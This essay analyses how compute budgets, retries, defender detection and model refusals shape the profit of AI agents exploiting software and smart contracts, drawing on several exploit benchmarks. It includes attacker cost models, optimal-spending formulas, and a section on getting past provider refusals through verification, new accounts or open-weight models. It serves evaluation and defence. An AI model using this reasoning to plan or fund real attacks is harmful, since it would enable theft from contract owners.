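In January 2026, Heelan described an experiment on QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. One of his agents had found a zero-day in it, so the models could not have seen an exploit for that flaw. He built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and asked them to exploit the flaw in six scenarios with different protections and goals. Each agent got ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a run that used all 30 million cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

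The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits, mostly in under an hour per challenge. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a file despite several layers of protection, in a version of QuickJS with its file functions removed. The successful run used 50 million tokens, so it would have failed under the usual limit of 30 million. It took just over three hours and cost about $50, but Heelan puts the true cost closer to $150 because he was running four agents in parallel.

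Heelan could solve harder scenarios by spending more, and he reached the limit of his budget before the limit of the models. But all the exploits started from one flaw in QuickJS, and he cautions that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex. The agents also got past the protections by using known gaps, as human experts usually do, rather than by finding a general way to defeat them.

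### Practising offline

Heelan's experiment is weaker evidence about attacks in which the agent has to search on the real target. He distinguishes problems that an agent can solve offline from those where a wrong move ends the search for good. An agent can develop an exploit on its own computer. After it breaks into a company's network, though, it has to explore while the defender may be watching, and one careless action could get it thrown out.

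He suggests watching a legitimate job with the same difficulty, the work of engineers who keep online services running. An agent doing that job can also make a mistake it can't undo, such as deleting a live database. If companies manage to sell agents that do this work, similar models could probably carry out more of an intrusion.

Even when a target allows only one attempt, an attacker can use extra compute offline to make the exploit reliable. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser flaw for which Claude Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time.

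An attacker can do nearly all the work of exploiting a public smart contract offline. Of the 541 thefts that Huang and colleagues collected for CyberChainBench, 425 involved contracts with published source code, and agents can partly reconstruct the source code of the others from the compiled version. A private copy of a contract behaves like the original because the same transactions from the same starting point always give the same result.

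Nearly all the thefts in that collection took a single transaction, which either takes full effect or changes nothing. If the real attack fails because a price has moved, the contract is unchanged and the thief has usually lost only a fee. Attacks that need several transactions are riskier. For example, a thief who first has to win a vote on how a contract operates gives the contract's owners time to react, and the thief can't find out how they would react by testing on a private copy.

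The company with $100,000 in a smart contract could add a safeguard that its maintenance agent cannot copy, such as a second person who has to approve withdrawals. An attacker would then have to carry out at least part of the attack on a live target.

### The limit on a live target

Suppose each attempt on a live target succeeds with probability p. If an attempt fails, the defender catches it with probability d and shuts the attacker out. P is the probability that an attacker who never gives up eventually succeeds.

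The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails unnoticed, and the attacker is back at the start with the same chance P. So

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × P

and solving for P gives

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p = 0.05 and d = 0.2, then P = 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%. Ten attempts give 19.5%, so all later attempts together add little more than one percentage point. On a resettable target, where d = 0, ten attempts would give 40% and the chance would keep rising towards 100%.

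| Chance per attempt (p) | Defender catches 5% of failures | 20% of failures | 50% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 51% | 21% | 10% |
| 20% | 83% | 56% | 33% |
| 50% | 95% | 83% | 67% |

Under this formula, unlimited attempts multiply the odds of success by 1/d. With d = 20%, the odds rise fivefold, from 1:19 on a single attempt to 5:19, which is a 21% chance. To exceed that limit, an attacker has to raise p or lower d. Doubling p to 10% would raise the limit to 36%, and halving d to 10% would raise it to 34%. Compute can still help with either, but the attacker has to use it for preparation or stealth instead of more attempts.

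The formula assumes that p and d are constant. If p varies between targets, the average limit is lower. In the extreme case where attempts always work on one target in twenty and never on the others, the average limit is 5%. An agent that learns from unnoticed failures can do better than the formula predicts, and so can an attacker who returns under another name after being shut out. But a defender may grow suspicious as failures accumulate, which raises d.

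There is little public evidence about d for AI attackers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on tasks that involve finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involve evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. These results suggest that the newer model improved much more at breaking in than at staying hidden, though the scores are not estimates of p or d on real systems.

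### Walls that more attempts do not get past

If p is zero, no number of attempts will help, even on a resettable target. The clearest example comes from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Lee and Brumley gave each agent the patch that fixed the flaw and scored how far it got, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its choice inside V8. All models had the same tools and a limit of 300 turns.

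The eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code and could often crash V8, but they almost never escaped its sandbox, a barrier that stops a flaw from affecting memory elsewhere in the program. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on any flaw under the common setup.

One public model got slightly further with a different scaffold. Cheng and colleagues note that the only other model on the ExploitBench leaderboard to achieve full code execution did so on 2 of the 41 flaws, using a proprietary scaffold. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, identifies the model as GPT-5.5.

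Extra effort helped only the model that was already succeeding. In a second version of the test, the software prompted agents that stopped early to use their remaining turns. Each version gave every model three tries per flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that counting both versions raised Mythos Preview's total from 18 flaws to 21, while the other models stayed at zero.

The public models were limited to 300 turns, and some might have succeeded with a much larger budget, as GPT-5.2 did in Heelan's hardest scenario. But the gap between models was also large on ExploitGym, a broader set of 898 known flaws with most protections switched off. With a limit of two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 15.

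AISI found an even sharper divide between models on Zero Energy. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A larger budget might have helped it, but GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took only 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute. An attacker who can choose between the two would do far better to spend money on GPT-6.2 Astra than on more runs of GPT-5.6 Sol.

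No security team was watching Zero Energy, so a failed step could not end the attack, and d in the formula was zero. The result therefore shows that the newer models could find a route through the network, but not how often they would have completed it if a defender had been looking for them.

A limit on what models can exploit can also disappear quickly. In September 2026, four months after the ExploitBench paper, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the benchmark. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, adds that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The original flaws had been public for longer, so the model may have learned about some of them in training, though the recent ones may also be harder. GPT-6 Astra still has limits, since Irregular found no successful attacks by it on fully hardened targets.

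### Why tests on smart contracts disagree

Three studies have tested Claude Opus 4.6 on smart-contract exploitation in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. It scored 58.3% on EVMbench's exploit tasks, failed on all 22 recent thefts used by Peng and colleagues, and scored 37.4% on CyberChainBench. The other four agents that Peng and colleagues tested also failed on all 22 thefts. The model was the same in all three studies, so the differences must come mostly from the tasks and the help it received.

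A fourth test, Cheng and colleagues' updated SCONE-bench, also used recent thefts, but its result was very different from Peng and colleagues'.

| | Peng and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 22 thefts since mid-February 2026 | 200 thefts from a public archive | 12 thefts reported since January 2026 |
| Told which function was faulty | No | Yes | No |
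| Effort allowed | Usually one run of up to 6 hours | 30 minutes, best attempt counts | Best of 8 runs |
| Measure | Exploits that made a net profit | Share of the original thief's profit | Simulated money taken |
| Best result | None | 43.7% | All 12 exploited, for $35 million |

Huang and colleagues' 43.7% is an average of partial scores. An agent that took half as much as the original thief scored 50% for that case. Peng and colleagues count any net profit as a success, so the difference in scoring can't explain why their agents got nothing.

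Knowing the location and type of the flaw must have helped the agents in CyberChainBench, but this probably explains only part of the gap. In a separate test by Peng and colleagues, Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 recent thefts they could grade, but it still exploited none. The agents in the exploit test spent most of their time reading code and looking up balances without settling on a plan. Some gave up after several failed transactions, and others could not put together the sequence of loans, approvals and trades that the theft required.

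Peng and colleagues' agents had twelve times as long as the agents in CyberChainBench, so they were not short of time. Better feedback may have mattered more. Huang and colleagues gave their agents a tool that ran each draft exploit on a copy of the blockchain and calculated the profit. Peng and colleagues' agents could also run tests on a copy, but they had to work out more of the procedure themselves.

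Models' memory of past thefts could also be part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues tested this by comparing older thefts with the 86 from 2025 onwards, which they say happened after every model's training data ended. Opus 4.7's exploit score fell only from 44.9% on the older thefts to 38.8% on the newer ones. However, Cheng and colleagues chose January 2026 as the latest training cutoff among Anthropic's models, so the newest models in CyberChainBench may have seen some of the 2025 thefts.

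On SCONE-bench, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts from thefts reported after its training data ended, and it had to find the flaws itself, so neither memory nor hints can explain the result. It was stronger than any model Peng and colleagues tested and had eight runs per contract, so both the model and the number of attempts may have contributed. Twelve contracts are too few to expect the same success elsewhere, but the result shows that AI agents can exploit at least some contracts from recent thefts.

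For the company with $100,000 at stake, choosing between these tests matters at least as much as choosing between good models. Its maintenance agent would have a week and could check every draft exploit on a private copy, as in CyberChainBench, but nobody would tell it where to look.

### Paying more for worse results

Price was a poor guide to success in CyberChainBench.

| Model | Cost per case | Exploit score |
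|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.92 | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $4.45 | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | $2.39 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.37 | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.34 | 17.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.11 | 3.6% |

Gemini cost the most and read about five times as many tokens as GPT-5.5, but scored less than half as much. Cheap models did not generally do better. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the exception, and the others in the table scored much lower. These comparisons are between models, so they don't show whether a bigger budget would help an attacker using any one of them.

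Within each case, an agent typically made no profit for many steps, then worked out the flaw and took nearly everything within the next few. An attacker can therefore hardly tell whether an unsuccessful run is about to succeed or never will. On the hardest cases, GPT-5.2 scored zero and GPT-5.5 scored 33.2%, so some unsuccessful runs would probably have failed however long they continued.

Raising a model's reasoning effort doesn't reliably help either. On EVMbench's exploit tasks, GPT-5.2 did best at low effort and worst at medium effort, with the two higher settings in between. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may overthink simple exploits. That would not explain why medium effort did worse than the higher settings, and since they ran most settings only once, chance could explain much of the pattern.

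### Refusals and account limits

An attacker also needs a model that will not refuse to develop exploits. The models in CyberChainBench, like those on Zero Energy, ran without safeguards where the provider allowed it. An ordinary customer could not arrange this.

Refusals can keep extra compute from helping. When Kassianik and colleagues first ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench's capture-the-flag challenges, it refused 106 of 117 attempts and solved 9.4%. The attempts cost $1.55 in total, so a larger budget would have gone unspent. After the researchers' account passed the first level of OpenAI's identity verification, the same model solved 87.2%.

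Verification may not explain the whole change, because OpenAI could have changed the service between the two sets of runs. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, fell from 79.5% to 72.6% over the same period. But a change from 106 refusals to a score of 87.2% is hard to explain unless the safeguards became much more permissive for that account.

OpenAI has since made refusals more robust. In its tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals and closer monitoring to accounts it considers risky.

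The formula for live targets applies here too, with the provider as the defender. Suppose the provider answers 8.5% of a customer's requests, and each refusal carries a 10% chance of losing the account. The customer would then have a 48% chance of getting at least one answer before losing the account. One answer is rarely enough for an attack that takes hundreds of steps, but an attacker may be able to open another account.

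Account checks probably offer weak protection against the company's own maintenance agent. Its operator has a legitimate reason to look for flaws in smart contracts and might well pass verification. A request to test an exploit on a private copy would look much the same whether the operator meant to fix the flaw or use it.

Open-weight models remove this limit for targets within their ability. Anyone can download one and run it without an account, so the provider can't refuse or monitor requests. DeepSeek v4 Flash never refused, and it solved about as many Cybench challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol did after verification. The best model in the comparison was GPT-5.5, at 94.1%.

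The gap between open and closed models is wider on harder targets. On CyberChainBench's medium-difficulty cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 50.5%. GLM-5.2 also fell well short of the best closed models on The Last Ones. An attacker who needs a more capable model than the open ones still has to get past a provider's safeguards or wait for open models to catch up.

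## How much an attacker should spend, and the profit that results

An attacker who can keep trying usually maximizes profit by continuing long after a tester would have stopped, because computation is so cheap compared with most payoffs. A short test can therefore underestimate the attacker's expected profit several-fold.

### When another dollar is worth spending

Suppose an attacker wants a prize V, can practise on a copy of the target and has posted no bond. It pays for computation until it has a working exploit or has spent B dollars, its spending cap. Let P(B) be the probability that it succeeds before reaching the cap, assuming it divides the money between runs as well as it can. Its expected profit is

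V × P(B) − ∫₀ᴮ (1 − P(b)) db

The first term is the expected prize and the integral is the expected spending. The attacker spends dollar b only if it is still searching at that point, which has probability 1 − P(b). The integral adds up these probabilities from the first dollar to the last.

Raising the cap increases the expected profit as long as

V × P′(B) > 1 − P(B)

P′(B) is the slope of the curve, the extra probability of success that one more dollar buys. Multiplying it by V gives the expected gain from that dollar. The right side is the expected cost, which is less than a dollar because an attacker who has already succeeded does not spend it.

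The attacker should keep spending while the next dollar's chance of success, given that all earlier spending failed, is greater than 1/V, where V is the value of the prize in dollars. For a $100,000 prize, that chance must be greater than 1 in 100,000.

An attacker can't observe P(B) for a single contract, so it has to estimate the curve from other targets.

### A worked case

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success after spending $10, and every doubling of the budget adds 5 percentage points:

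P(B) = 0.10 + 0.05 × log₂(B / 10)

The shape follows AISI's finding that each doubling brings a roughly equal gain, but the numbers are only illustrative. The table shows the results for a $100,000 prize, counting the first $10 as spent in full.

| Spending cap | Chance of success | Expected spending | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10% | $10 | $9,990 |
| $100 | 27% | $81 | $26,500 |
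| $1,000 | 43% | $640 | $42,600 |
| $20,600 | 65% | $8,700 | $56,400 |
| $100,000 | 76% | $30,800 | $45,700 |

The slope of this curve is about 0.072/B. Raising the cap from $10 to $11 adds about $721 to the expected gain and 90 cents to the average cost. The best cap is about $20,600, where one more dollar adds 35 cents to both. The attacker then expects a profit of about $56,000, while someone who had seen only the $10 test would have guessed $10,000.

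The attacker doesn't need to find the exact best spending cap. A cap of $1,000 still yields three-quarters of the maximum profit, and a cap equal to the prize yields about four-fifths.

Under this rule, an attacker pursuing a $10 million prize keeps spending until the attack succeeds. The curve reaches 100% after 18 doublings, at a spending cap of about $2.6 million. Many searches end much sooner, so average spending is about $189,000 and expected profit is $9.8 million, or 98% of the prize. The $10 test would have implied an expected profit of $1 million. On this curve, any prize above about $1 million is worth pursuing until the attack succeeds.

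All of this assumes that the curve keeps rising at the same rate, far beyond what anyone has measured. AISI observed this steady rise in runs that each cost less than $60, while the best cap for the $100,000 prize is about $20,000, or 11 doublings past $10.

If the curve instead levelled off at 40%, which it reaches at $640, an attacker who kept spending up to $20,600 would expect a profit of about $27,600. Stopping at $640 would raise that to $39,600. With the $10 million prize, searching up to $2.6 million would earn about $2.4 million on average, compared with $9.8 million if the curve kept rising. Profit also depends on the slope. If each doubling of spending added only 2 points, the best cap for the $100,000 prize would be about $4,000 and the expected profit about $24,000, though the $10 test would give the same result.

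### Cost per success

Whether an attack is profitable depends on the cost of each attempt as well as the success rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes a similar measure for language models in general, drawing on the economics of production.

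Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a one-day | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Successful runs cost less than average because the agent stops when it reaches the goal, while many failed runs use their whole budget. The successful run on the cryptography challenge cost $2.87, but this understates the price of an exploit because an attacker would also have to pay for nearly 60 failed runs.

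These figures may be very imprecise. The success rates of 1.7% and 4.16% are consistent with one success in 60 runs and one in 24. If each rests on a single success, a second would have roughly halved the cost.

If every run has the same chance p of success and costs c, the average cost per success is c/p. The chance of success per dollar never changes, so the attacker should keep going until a run succeeds if the prize V is greater than c/p, and should not start otherwise. With a 1.7% success rate at $3.81 a run, an attacker who follows this rule can expect to make about $99,800 from a $100,000 prize, compared with about $1,700 from a single run.

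The worked case is much less favourable to the attacker. If each $10 run had an independent 10% chance of success on every target, seven runs would bring the total chance above 50% for $70. The curve doesn't reach 50% until $2,560. A curve that rises this slowly makes sense only if some targets are much harder than others.

Irregular says the measure suits attackers who can retry freely or choose among many targets. It matters less to a spy agency attacking one well-defended system, where a failed attempt may alert the defender. The measure can't be calculated for a task that no run has solved, so Irregular wants testers to report how much they spent before giving up on it, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

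### The best budget for a single run

An attacker who plans many runs also has to decide when to abandon each one. AISI expected the cost per success to fall and then rise as the budget per run grows. Its own tests and Irregular's on difficult challenges both showed this pattern.

With a very small budget, the attacker pays for the agent to read the code, but the money runs out before the agent can finish an exploit. A larger budget lets some runs finish. Beyond a certain point, in most of the runs still going, the agent has made a fatal mistake, is following a useless idea or faces a problem the model can't solve, so spending more mainly makes the failures more expensive.

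Suppose, for example, that 20% of runs would succeed after spending between $5 and $10, spread evenly over that range, and the others never would. The cost per success depends on the limit for each run:

| Limit per run | Runs that succeed | Average cost of a run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 0% | $4.00 | no successes |
| $7.50 | 10% | $7.38 | $74 |
| $10 | 20% | $9.50 | $48 |
| $50 | 20% | $41.50 | $208 |

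Computer scientists solved the general problem long before language models existed, by studying Las Vegas algorithms. These always give a correct answer but take a random amount of time, much like an agent that searches until a verifier accepts its exploit. If the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to stop every run at the same time limit and restart. The best limit minimises a run's expected running time divided by its chance of success. *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) applied this rule to training a small neural network. Restarting after 418 passes through the data cut the expected training time by 40%.

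An attacker facing a new target doesn't know the distribution of run times. But *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) describes an older result that a simple universal sequence of run limits comes close to the best expected time without that knowledge. So an attacker can search fairly efficiently without a published curve, provided that a fresh run has a new chance of success.

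The limit with the lowest cost per success isn't necessarily the one that earns the most. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved more capture-the-flag challenges with a limit of $2.10 per run than with $0.80, but the total cost of its 117 runs rose from $30.43 to $48.88. The cost per successful run went up from about $0.34 to $0.48. (The paper gives $1.03 and $1.45 because it divides the cost of three runs per challenge by the number of challenges solved.)

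The higher limit produced about 12 more successes, at roughly $1.53 each. An attacker with a fixed budget and many similar targets would do better to keep the $0.80 limit and attack more targets. An attacker interested in a single contract holding $100,000 would pay for the higher limit.

### The simulated thefts in SCONE-bench

Xiao and colleagues took SCONE-bench's 405 contracts from DeFiHackLabs, a public archive of real thefts. They used three language models to screen out thefts that depended on something other than a flaw in the code, such as a stolen key, and settled cases where the models disagreed by hand.

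For each contract, the agent gets the source code and details such as token balances, and has an hour to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The researchers convert the gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds, counting the best of eight runs. Of 34 contracts attacked after the models' training cutoffs, three models together exploited 19 and took up to $4.6 million. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 most recent contracts and took $3.7 million.

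On the 12 newer thefts in Cheng and colleagues' May 2026 update, Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Most of the gap came from contracts that other models failed to exploit. No other model exploited Makina in eight runs, and Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit Truebit.

Cheng and colleagues estimate that simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months before it. This trend depends heavily on a few large contracts. DL News puts the real theft from Truebit at $26 million, so one contract may account for much of the $35 million. Because Mythos Preview exploited every contract, a better model could raise the total only by taking more per contract.

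### Most of the money goes on contracts without a flaw

Xiao and colleagues point out that SCONE-bench can't show whether an attack would be profitable, because every contract in it is known to be vulnerable. A real attacker who isn't after a particular contract first has to find one with a flaw.

To estimate what that costs, they started with 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain over six months. They kept those that issued a standard type of token, had traded recently, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading on exchanges. This left 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, which they scanned in simulation in October 2025.

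GPT-5 ran once on each contract. The average run cost $1.22 and the whole scan cost $3,476. It found two unknown flaws, together worth $3,694. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and brought in $1,847, leaving a profit of $109. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the same number of flaws, but its runs cost more.

Nearly all the money went on the 2,847 runs that found nothing. At the average price, the two successful runs would have cost $2.44 between them. Let r be the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, s the agent's chance of exploiting one, R the average revenue from an exploit and c the cost of a run. Then

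expected profit per contract = r × s × R − c

In the scan, r × s was 2 in 2,849, or 0.07%, which gives a profit of about 8 cents per contract. Nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed, so r and s can't be estimated separately.

With a margin this thin, small changes in the search can greatly change the profit. A filter that removed half of the contracts without a flaw and kept both flawed ones would halve the cost and raise the total profit from $218 to nearly $2,000. But one flaw was worth about $2,500 and the other about half that, so missing either would have turned the profit into a loss. The scan shows that an agent can find valuable new flaws cheaply, but two successes are too few to show that scanning is reliably profitable.

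Xiao and colleagues also report that the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude. They conclude that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money. That conclusion follows for contracts already known to be vulnerable, but in a scan, the saving would be that large only if the agents also became cheaper to run on contracts where they find nothing.

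Gervais and Zhou built a similar model for A1, their exploit-writing system, but included the probability that the agent finishes before the opportunity closes. They estimated this probability from how long past flaws existed before someone exploited them. Half of the flaws they could date had existed for more than 24 days. If one contract in a thousand has a flaw, they estimate that an attacker breaks even when exploits are worth $6,000, and a defender when they are worth $60,000. Presumably the defender needs more because the bounty for reporting a flaw is only part of the money at risk.

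The company with $100,000 in a smart contract faces an attacker with better odds than in either model, because its maintenance agent already has a valuable target and doesn't have to pay to search thousands of others. Even if the contract were no more likely to be exploitable than those in the scan, a $1.22 run against it would have an expected revenue of about $70.

### How much the agent takes

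V also depends on the agent. By exploiting the same flaw in SCONE-bench, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to Opus searching systematically for everything the flaw exposed.

Even if both agents had the same chance of success, the expected prize would be three times as large for Opus. The stopping rule would also justify running Opus longer, since a chance of success per dollar one-third as high would be enough to continue. A defender who measures V with one agent therefore has only a lower bound on what another could take.

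Models with similar average scores can also make very different amounts of money. The table shows four of the models that Huang and colleagues tested in CyberChainBench, scored by the average share of the original thief's profit that they captured.

| Model | Exploit score | Total simulated profit | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $57.4 million | $2.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | $25.3 million | $3.27 |
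| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.4% | $24.2 million | $3.51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | $44.7 million | $0.37 |

The score gives every case equal weight, but a few cases account for most of the money. Across the wider collection, the median theft was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. The largest theft, $513 million, made up nearly half the total. GPT-5.5 may have earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 by succeeding on only a few more of the largest contracts, so the totals are a less reliable guide to skill than the scores.

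The prize can also change while the agent stays the same. One of the two flaws in the scan was worth about $2,500 in October 2025, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to trade against. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount stolen from a contract depended most on how much money it held at the time, and had almost no link to the complexity of its code. A company that lets its balance grow during the week of maintenance therefore raises V, even if the code doesn't change.

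### Simulated revenue and realised profit

GPT-5.5's total on CyberChainBench cost about $478 in compute, a return of roughly 120,000 to one. An attacker could expect that return only if they knew in advance which contracts were faulty and where the faults were.

The cost of searching explains only part of the difference. At the scan's rate of one exploit per 1,425 contracts, finding 200 would take about 285,000 runs and cost roughly $680,000 at GPT-5.5's price per case, which is still little compared with $57.4 million. The size of the prizes matters more. They averaged $287,000 per case for GPT-5.5 and $1,847 per exploit in the scan, because an archive of thefts contains contracts that were worth robbing and most newly deployed contracts hold very little.

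Simulated attackers also get advantages that real ones would have to pay for. SCONE-bench agents start with a million units of the blockchain's currency, which a real thief would have to own or borrow. The dollar totals leave out the cost of laundering the money and the risk of being caught.

Other people may also reach the money first. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the funds exposed by one of the flaws their scan found, an anonymous hacker recovered the money and returned it to its owners. A real attacker found the other flaw four days after the agent did and took about $1,000. An AI attacker that had waited a week would have earned nothing from either flaw.

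Real losses are large, but they don't measure what AI attackers earn. According to LCX, the security firm CertiK counted more than $1.3 billion lost in 344 incidents in the first half of 2026. CertiK could not say how many involved AI, because an exploit rarely contains evidence of how its author found the flaw. In the Truebit theft, for example, a researcher told DL News that AI was likely involved, but nobody has confirmed it.

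## What a limited test can say about a better-funded attacker

An attacker after a $100,000 prize may find it worth spending thousands of dollars, while testers often stop a run after $10 or $20. Putting an upper bound on the attacker's profit therefore requires estimating what the run would have achieved with a larger budget. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes sharply rising compute costs and shorter access to new models before release, so outside testers are unlikely to close this gap soon.

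### Runs that fail and runs that reach the cap

An agent's score at a fixed budget is normally a lower bound on what a better-funded attacker can reach, but a small test can overstate the true success rate by chance. The bound also fails if the agent had help that a real attacker would lack, such as a hint or a published solution in its training data.

How far the attacker could exceed the bound depends on how the unsuccessful runs ended. A higher spending cap might have helped an agent that was still working when it reached the cap, but not one that gave up with money left. Statisticians call a run that was stopped by its cap censored, because it shows only that success would have taken more than the cap, if it was possible at all.

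McFadyen and colleagues tallied the outcomes of runs in which agents learned whether each answer was right. The last column of the table is calculated as if every run that ran out of tokens would eventually have succeeded.

| Benchmark | Solved | Stopped after repeating an answer | Ran out of tokens | Most that a larger budget could give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 79.0% |
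| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 69.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 69.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 53.7% |

More tokens per run could have added at most 13 percentage points on TerminalBench and almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro. These limits hold only under the researchers' rule that a run ends after three equivalent answers in a row, and an attacker could start a new run instead of stopping there.

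A low spending cap can also hide whether more money would help. Kassianik and colleagues measured almost no gain for DeepSeek v4 Pro from spending more than $0.80 per attempt on Cybench. They warn against concluding that the model can't benefit from a larger budget, because its cap was so low that the test included little spending above $0.80.

Token caps cut off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Individual tasks vary a lot, but an agent's failure within 2.5 million tokens is probably weak evidence of whether it could exploit a flaw that would take an expert several days. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that raising them further would not increase the set of tasks a model can solve.

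Low token caps also make progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in the length of tasks they can complete is about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with a cap of 2.5 million.

### What no success in 110 trials allows

The five agents that Peng and colleagues ran against 22 recent thefts produced no complete exploit in 110 trials. That doesn't mean the success rate was zero. If the trials were independent and each had the same chance p of success, the chance that all of them would fail is (1 − p)^110. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this 5%:

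p = 1 − 0.05^(1/110) ≈ 2.7%

With any higher p, at least one trial would have succeeded more than 95% of the time. For an attacker who makes k attempts after a test with n failures, the upper limit on the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

After 110 failures, the upper limit on the chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts is about 93%. The test is therefore compatible with an expected theft from the company's $100,000 contract of $2,700 in one attempt, or $93,000 in a hundred. Both amounts are upper limits, not estimates, and the true chance of success per attempt, p, may be zero.

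To bring the limit down to 5%, a tester needs about 58 failed trials for every attempt the attacker can afford. For an attacker who makes 100 attempts, that is about 5,840 failed trials. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, and at that price per trial the test would cost nearly $1 million. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) puts the cost of a run of AISI's cyber-range evaluation much higher, at roughly $3,000 to $5,000.

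The 110 trials were not independent, because five agents attacked the same 22 contracts. If one agent's failure on a contract means every agent would fail on it, the test amounts to 22 trials, and the upper limit rises from 2.7% to 12.7%. But in that case, the attacker's chance of success would stay at or below 12.7% however many times it retried.

The test doesn't distinguish between these cases because the agents usually ran only once on each contract. The worst case for a defender is that all the contracts are equally hard, which gives 93%, so a cautious bound has to allow for that figure.

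Two other kinds of dependence make the attacker look weaker than it is. The 2.7% upper limit is an average over five agents, but an attacker would use the best one. Each agent had only 22 trials, so the upper limit for any single agent is 12.7% per attempt, and at that rate at least one of a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed. The agents may also have failed for a shared reason, such as a missing tool. In that case, more runs with the same setup would also have failed, while an attacker with a better scaffold might have succeeded quickly. The statistical limit accounts for bad luck in the trials but not for a change of model or tools. Claude Mythos Preview later exploited all 12 recent contracts in SCONE-bench.

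Testers can reduce some of this uncertainty by choosing their trials better. AISI proposes that they keep sampling the tasks whose results are still uncertain and stop once they reach a level of precision chosen in advance. AISI has also published HiBayES, which applies hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation results. These models can estimate how much success varies between tasks, instead of treating every run as independent evidence.

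### Extending the curve past the data

A tester who can't afford the attacker's budget can measure how success rises with spending across cheaper runs, then extrapolate to the attacker's budget. The usual method, which Kassianik and colleagues used, is to do one set of long runs and then count how many would have succeeded under lower caps. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that this is valid only if the agents did not plan around their budget. An agent that expects to work for a week may start differently from one that expects to work for a day.

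To judge whether success was still rising at the cap, McFadyen and colleagues used the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (success at the cap − success at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

Suppose a test makes 355 runs with a cap of 50 million tokens, and 43% succeed, including 11 runs that succeeded only after 25 million tokens. Those 11 are 3.1% of all runs, so doubling the budget from 25 million to 50 million tokens added 3.1 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. A straight line on a logarithmic scale then predicts 53% success at 500 million tokens. But with only 11 runs to estimate it from, the slope could be anywhere from 5 to 18 points, which puts the forecast between 48% and 61% even if the line stays straight.

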